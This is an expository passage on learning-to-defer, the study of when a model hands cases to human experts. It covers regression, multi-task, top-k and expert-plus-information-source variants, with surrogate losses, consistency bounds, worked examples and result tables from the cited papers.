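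With one expert, the single-stage and two-stage formulas both reduce to the expert's cost times $\ell(g,0)$ plus the predictor's loss times $\ell(g,1)$. The 2025 loss for a frozen classifier and one expert has the same form.

Mao and colleagues tested both methods on three datasets. The table gives the system's mean squared error without fees, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Predictor alone | One expert, single-stage | One expert, two-stage | Three experts, single-stage | Three experts, two-stage |
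|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 23.35 | 18.98 | 18.64 | 8.53 | 8.81 |
| Housing | 22.72 | 14.85 | 16.26 | 12.43 | 12.02 |
| Concrete | 120.20 | 104.38 | 114.73 | 37.83 | 36.75 |

Deferral lowered the error on every dataset. Joint training had its largest lead on Concrete with one expert, but that lead disappeared with three. One would expect this from the predictor's weights, but the standard deviations in the table are too large to confirm it.

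### Two outputs from one agent

An object detector has to name an object and also locate it. Separate rejectors for the two outputs could send the name to one agent and the location to another, which makes little sense if whoever looks at the image does both. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning*, handle this by giving each agent a single cost for both outputs:

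$$c_j=\lambda_{\text{cla}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{wrong class}]+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,(\text{regression loss})+\beta_j$$

The developer chooses the weights $\lambda_{\text{cla}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$. The term $\beta_j$ is the agent's fee, which is zero for the model itself. The surrogate is the two-stage regression loss with these new costs, so the rejector learns to choose one agent for both outputs.

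The weights can change that choice. Suppose the model predicts the wrong class for 10% of patients like this one and has an average regression loss of 1.5, while the expert's figures are 30% and 0.4. With equal weights and no fee, the costs are 1.6 for the model and 0.7 for the expert, so the case goes to the expert. If a wrong class counts ten times as much, the costs are 2.5 and 3.4, and the case stays with the model. Consistency guarantees the best choice for the given weights, but the developer must decide how serious each kind of error is.

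For the logistic loss, the bound implies that the excess deferral loss is at most

$$\epsilon_1+\sqrt{2S\epsilon_2},$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the model's excess combined cost and $S$ is $J$ times the average total cost. The regression bound has the largest possible total cost in place of the average, so this version is tighter. (The printed $S$ varies with the input. Averaging it over inputs gives a valid bound because $\sqrt{S\epsilon}$ is jointly concave in $S$ and $\epsilon$.) As with the other bounds, restricted model classes add minimizability gaps.

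The main comparison uses MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, to predict whether a patient will die and how long the patient will stay. Montreuil and colleagues divided the patients into six clusters and simulated two experts. Each expert is always right about mortality in three clusters and about length of stay in a partly overlapping set of three. The baselines train the rejector on only one of the two outputs.

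| Rejector trained on | Mortality accuracy | Length-of-stay loss | Kept by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality only | 71.3% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Length of stay only | 50.7% | 1.18 | 38% |
| Both | 70.0% | 1.28 | 66% |

Adding the mortality error rate to the length-of-stay loss gives 1.74, 1.67 and 1.58, so the combined rejector is best if one agent must provide both answers and the two losses count equally. If the answers could come from different agents, using each baseline for its own output would give 71.3% and 1.18, which is better on both measures. Montreuil and colleagues say the two hospital tasks can be treated independently, so the experiment shows the value of a combined cost only when one agent must do both. That requirement is more natural in object detection, which they also tested.

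### Several experts for the same case

A hospital may want a second opinion or a panel's view. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) lets the system select the $k$ highest-scoring options. These options are the $K$ classes and $J$ experts in the single-stage version, and the frozen predictor and the experts in the two-stage version.

The usual deferral loss assumes that the system either predicts or defers. A selected set can contain the right class and two experts, one of them wrong, so that distinction no longer works. Montreuil and colleagues give every option its own cost, made up of its error and any fee, and charge the system for everything it selects:

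$$L_k=\sum_{i\in\Pi_k(x)}c_i$$

Here $\Pi_k(x)$ is the selected set. The best set consists of the $k$ options with the lowest expected costs. With $n$ options and a total cost of $T$, the same rewriting as in regression gives

$$L_k=\sum_{i}(T-c_i)\,\mathbb{1}[i\notin\Pi_k(x)]-(n-1-k)\,T.$$

The number $k$ appears in the indicator and in a term that the scores cannot change. Montreuil and colleagues replace the indicator with $\ell(g,i)$, which is an upper bound on it for every $k$. The resulting surrogate is

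$$\sum_i(T-c_i)\,\ell(g,i),$$

and it does not contain $k$ at all. A developer can train the system once and decide later how many experts to consult.

One set of scores can be used for every $k$ because minimizing the surrogate ranks all the options. In the running example, the expected costs are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the classes and 0.3 and 0.5 for the experts, which add up to 2.8. Subtracting each cost from this total gives weights of 2.4, 2.1, 1.9, 2.5 and 2.3. For $k=1$ the system selects expert 1, for $k=2$ it adds class 1, and for $k=3$ it adds expert 2.

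With the logistic loss, the published bound implies that the excess loss is at most $k\sqrt{2S\epsilon}$, where $S$ is $n-1$ times the average total cost. In the example, $S$ is 11.2, so for $\epsilon=0.01$ the limit is 0.47 when $k=1$ and 0.95 when $k=2$. Montreuil and colleagues conclude that the excess loss depends explicitly on $k$.

The factor $k$ is unnecessary for the logistic loss with unrestricted scores. Pair each wrongly selected option $a$ with a wrongly omitted option $b$. As in the earlier direct calculation, a pair with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ adds at least

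$$\frac{(w_b-w_a)^2}{2(w_a+w_b)}$$

to the surrogate excess. The pairs do not overlap, so their weights add up to at most the total weight, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the combined regret to $\sqrt{2S\epsilon}$ for every $k$. When $k=n$, the system selects everything and the true regret is zero, although the published bound is then at its largest.

Setting $k=1$ gives the usual deferral loss and Bayes rule, but not the additive softmax loss. In *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) prove a separate guarantee for ranking classes and experts together, using a loss with different weights. For a case with ten classes and one expert who is right, the additive softmax loss is lowest when the true class and the expert each have an output of 0.5. The top-$k$ loss is lowest when each has an output of 0.100 and every wrong class has 0.089. The ranking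 is still correct, but the network has to learn it from much smaller differences between outputs.

The guarantee also covers only the sum of the individual costs, not the accuracy of the panel's combined answer. Suppose experts 1 and 2 are right on the same 70% of cases and expert 3 is right on the other 30%. For $k=2$, the lowest-cost experts are 1 and 2, who are both wrong on 30% of cases, whereas either expert 1 or expert 3 is right on every case. Choosing complementary experts would require a cost for the whole set rather than a sum of individual costs.

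The summed loss is also unsuitable for choosing $k$, the number of experts to consult, because adding an option never lowers it. Montreuil and colleagues therefore train a second model to choose $k$ for each input, keeping the order of the experts fixed. This model's loss combines the error of the panel's answer with the consultation fees.

### An expert and extra information

Some experts do better with additional information, such as a retrieved document or a laboratory test. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses an expert and an information source together, before seeing what the source contains. The system can also choose no source. The Bayes rule is to find the lowest-cost source for each expert and then compare the experts at those costs.

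A natural surrogate uses one score to choose between two experts and another for each expert's choice of source, then multiplies the corresponding losses. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this product is not Bayes consistent with logistic or exponential losses. In their example, each expert can work with or without one source.

| | Cost without the source | Cost with the source | Lowest cost | Cost as the router sees it |
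|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The last column applies to the exponential loss. If an expert has cost $u$ without the source and $v$ with it, the best source score $t$ minimises $ue^{-t}+ve^{t}$, and the minimum is $2\sqrt{uv}$. The system correctly rejects the source for expert 1, but the source's high cost still raises the value the router uses. The system therefore picks expert 2 and incurs a cost of 0.20 instead of 0.10, even with unlimited data.

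Treating every expert–source pair as one option removes the problem. The pair loss weights each pair by $B-c$, where $c$ is the pair's cost and $B$ is a fixed upper limit on all costs, and trains one softmax over the pairs. With $B=1$ in the example, expert 1 has weight 0.9 without the source and 0.1 with it, while expert 2 has weight 0.8 either way, so the system chooses expert 1 without the source. This loss is Bayes consistent.

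Its weakness is noise when the training records contain only some of the sources. The standard correction divides each observed term by the probability that the source was acquired. Suppose a pair never makes a mistake and has no fee, $B$ is 1.5, and a quarter of 1,000 records include the source. The pair's true cost is zero, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.08 because the number of records with the source varies by chance.

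Montreuil and colleagues propose a second consistent loss that reduces this noise. They use one expert, given no extra information, as a reference whose errors are known on every record. The system learns how often the reference is wrong, and how often each pair is wrong when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong. If the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, and a pair's error rate is 10% when the reference is right and 60% when the reference is wrong, the pair's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The system then adds each pair's fees to its error rate and picks the pair with the lowest total.

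If each error has a cost of 1, there are $N$ pairs, and the reference term has a large enough weight, the excess deferral loss is at most $\sqrt{N\epsilon}$. The $N$ appears partly because the loss divides the pairs' terms by $N$.

### The shared reduction

The regression, multi-task, top-$k$ and pair losses all turn deferral into weighted multiclass classification over the available agents, or over agents paired with sources. Apart from the extra predictor term in single-stage regression, they have the form

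$$\sum_i(b-c_i)\,\ell(g,i),$$

where $b$ may differ between cases but must be the same for every option on a given case. The reference-conditional loss is an exception, since it estimates each pair's cost with yes-or-no losses and compares the estimates afterwards.

The choice of $b$ affects how clearly the logistic loss separates good choices from bad ones, but not how it ranks the options at its minimum. If the weights are nonnegative, the direct calculation shows that the excess loss from choosing a single option is at most $2\sqrt{b\epsilon}$. For the two-stage classification loss, $b$ is 1, but for the regression, multi-task and top-$k$ losses it is the total cost of all the options, which grows as experts are added.

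Suppose a frozen classifier is wrong 40% of the time, expert 1 is wrong 30% of the time, and 19 other experts are wrong half the time. With $b=1$, the system wrongly keeps the case only if the surrogate excess reaches about 0.004, but with $b$ equal to the total cost, about 0.00025 is enough. For a frozen predictor choosing one expert, replacing the total cost with a fixed upper limit on the costs stops $b$ from growing with the number of experts and keeps the guarantee, although a limit set by a few very large errors would also make the options harder to tell apart. Single-stage regression cannot make this replacement, because it needs the other options' costs in the weights to train the predictor in the right direction.
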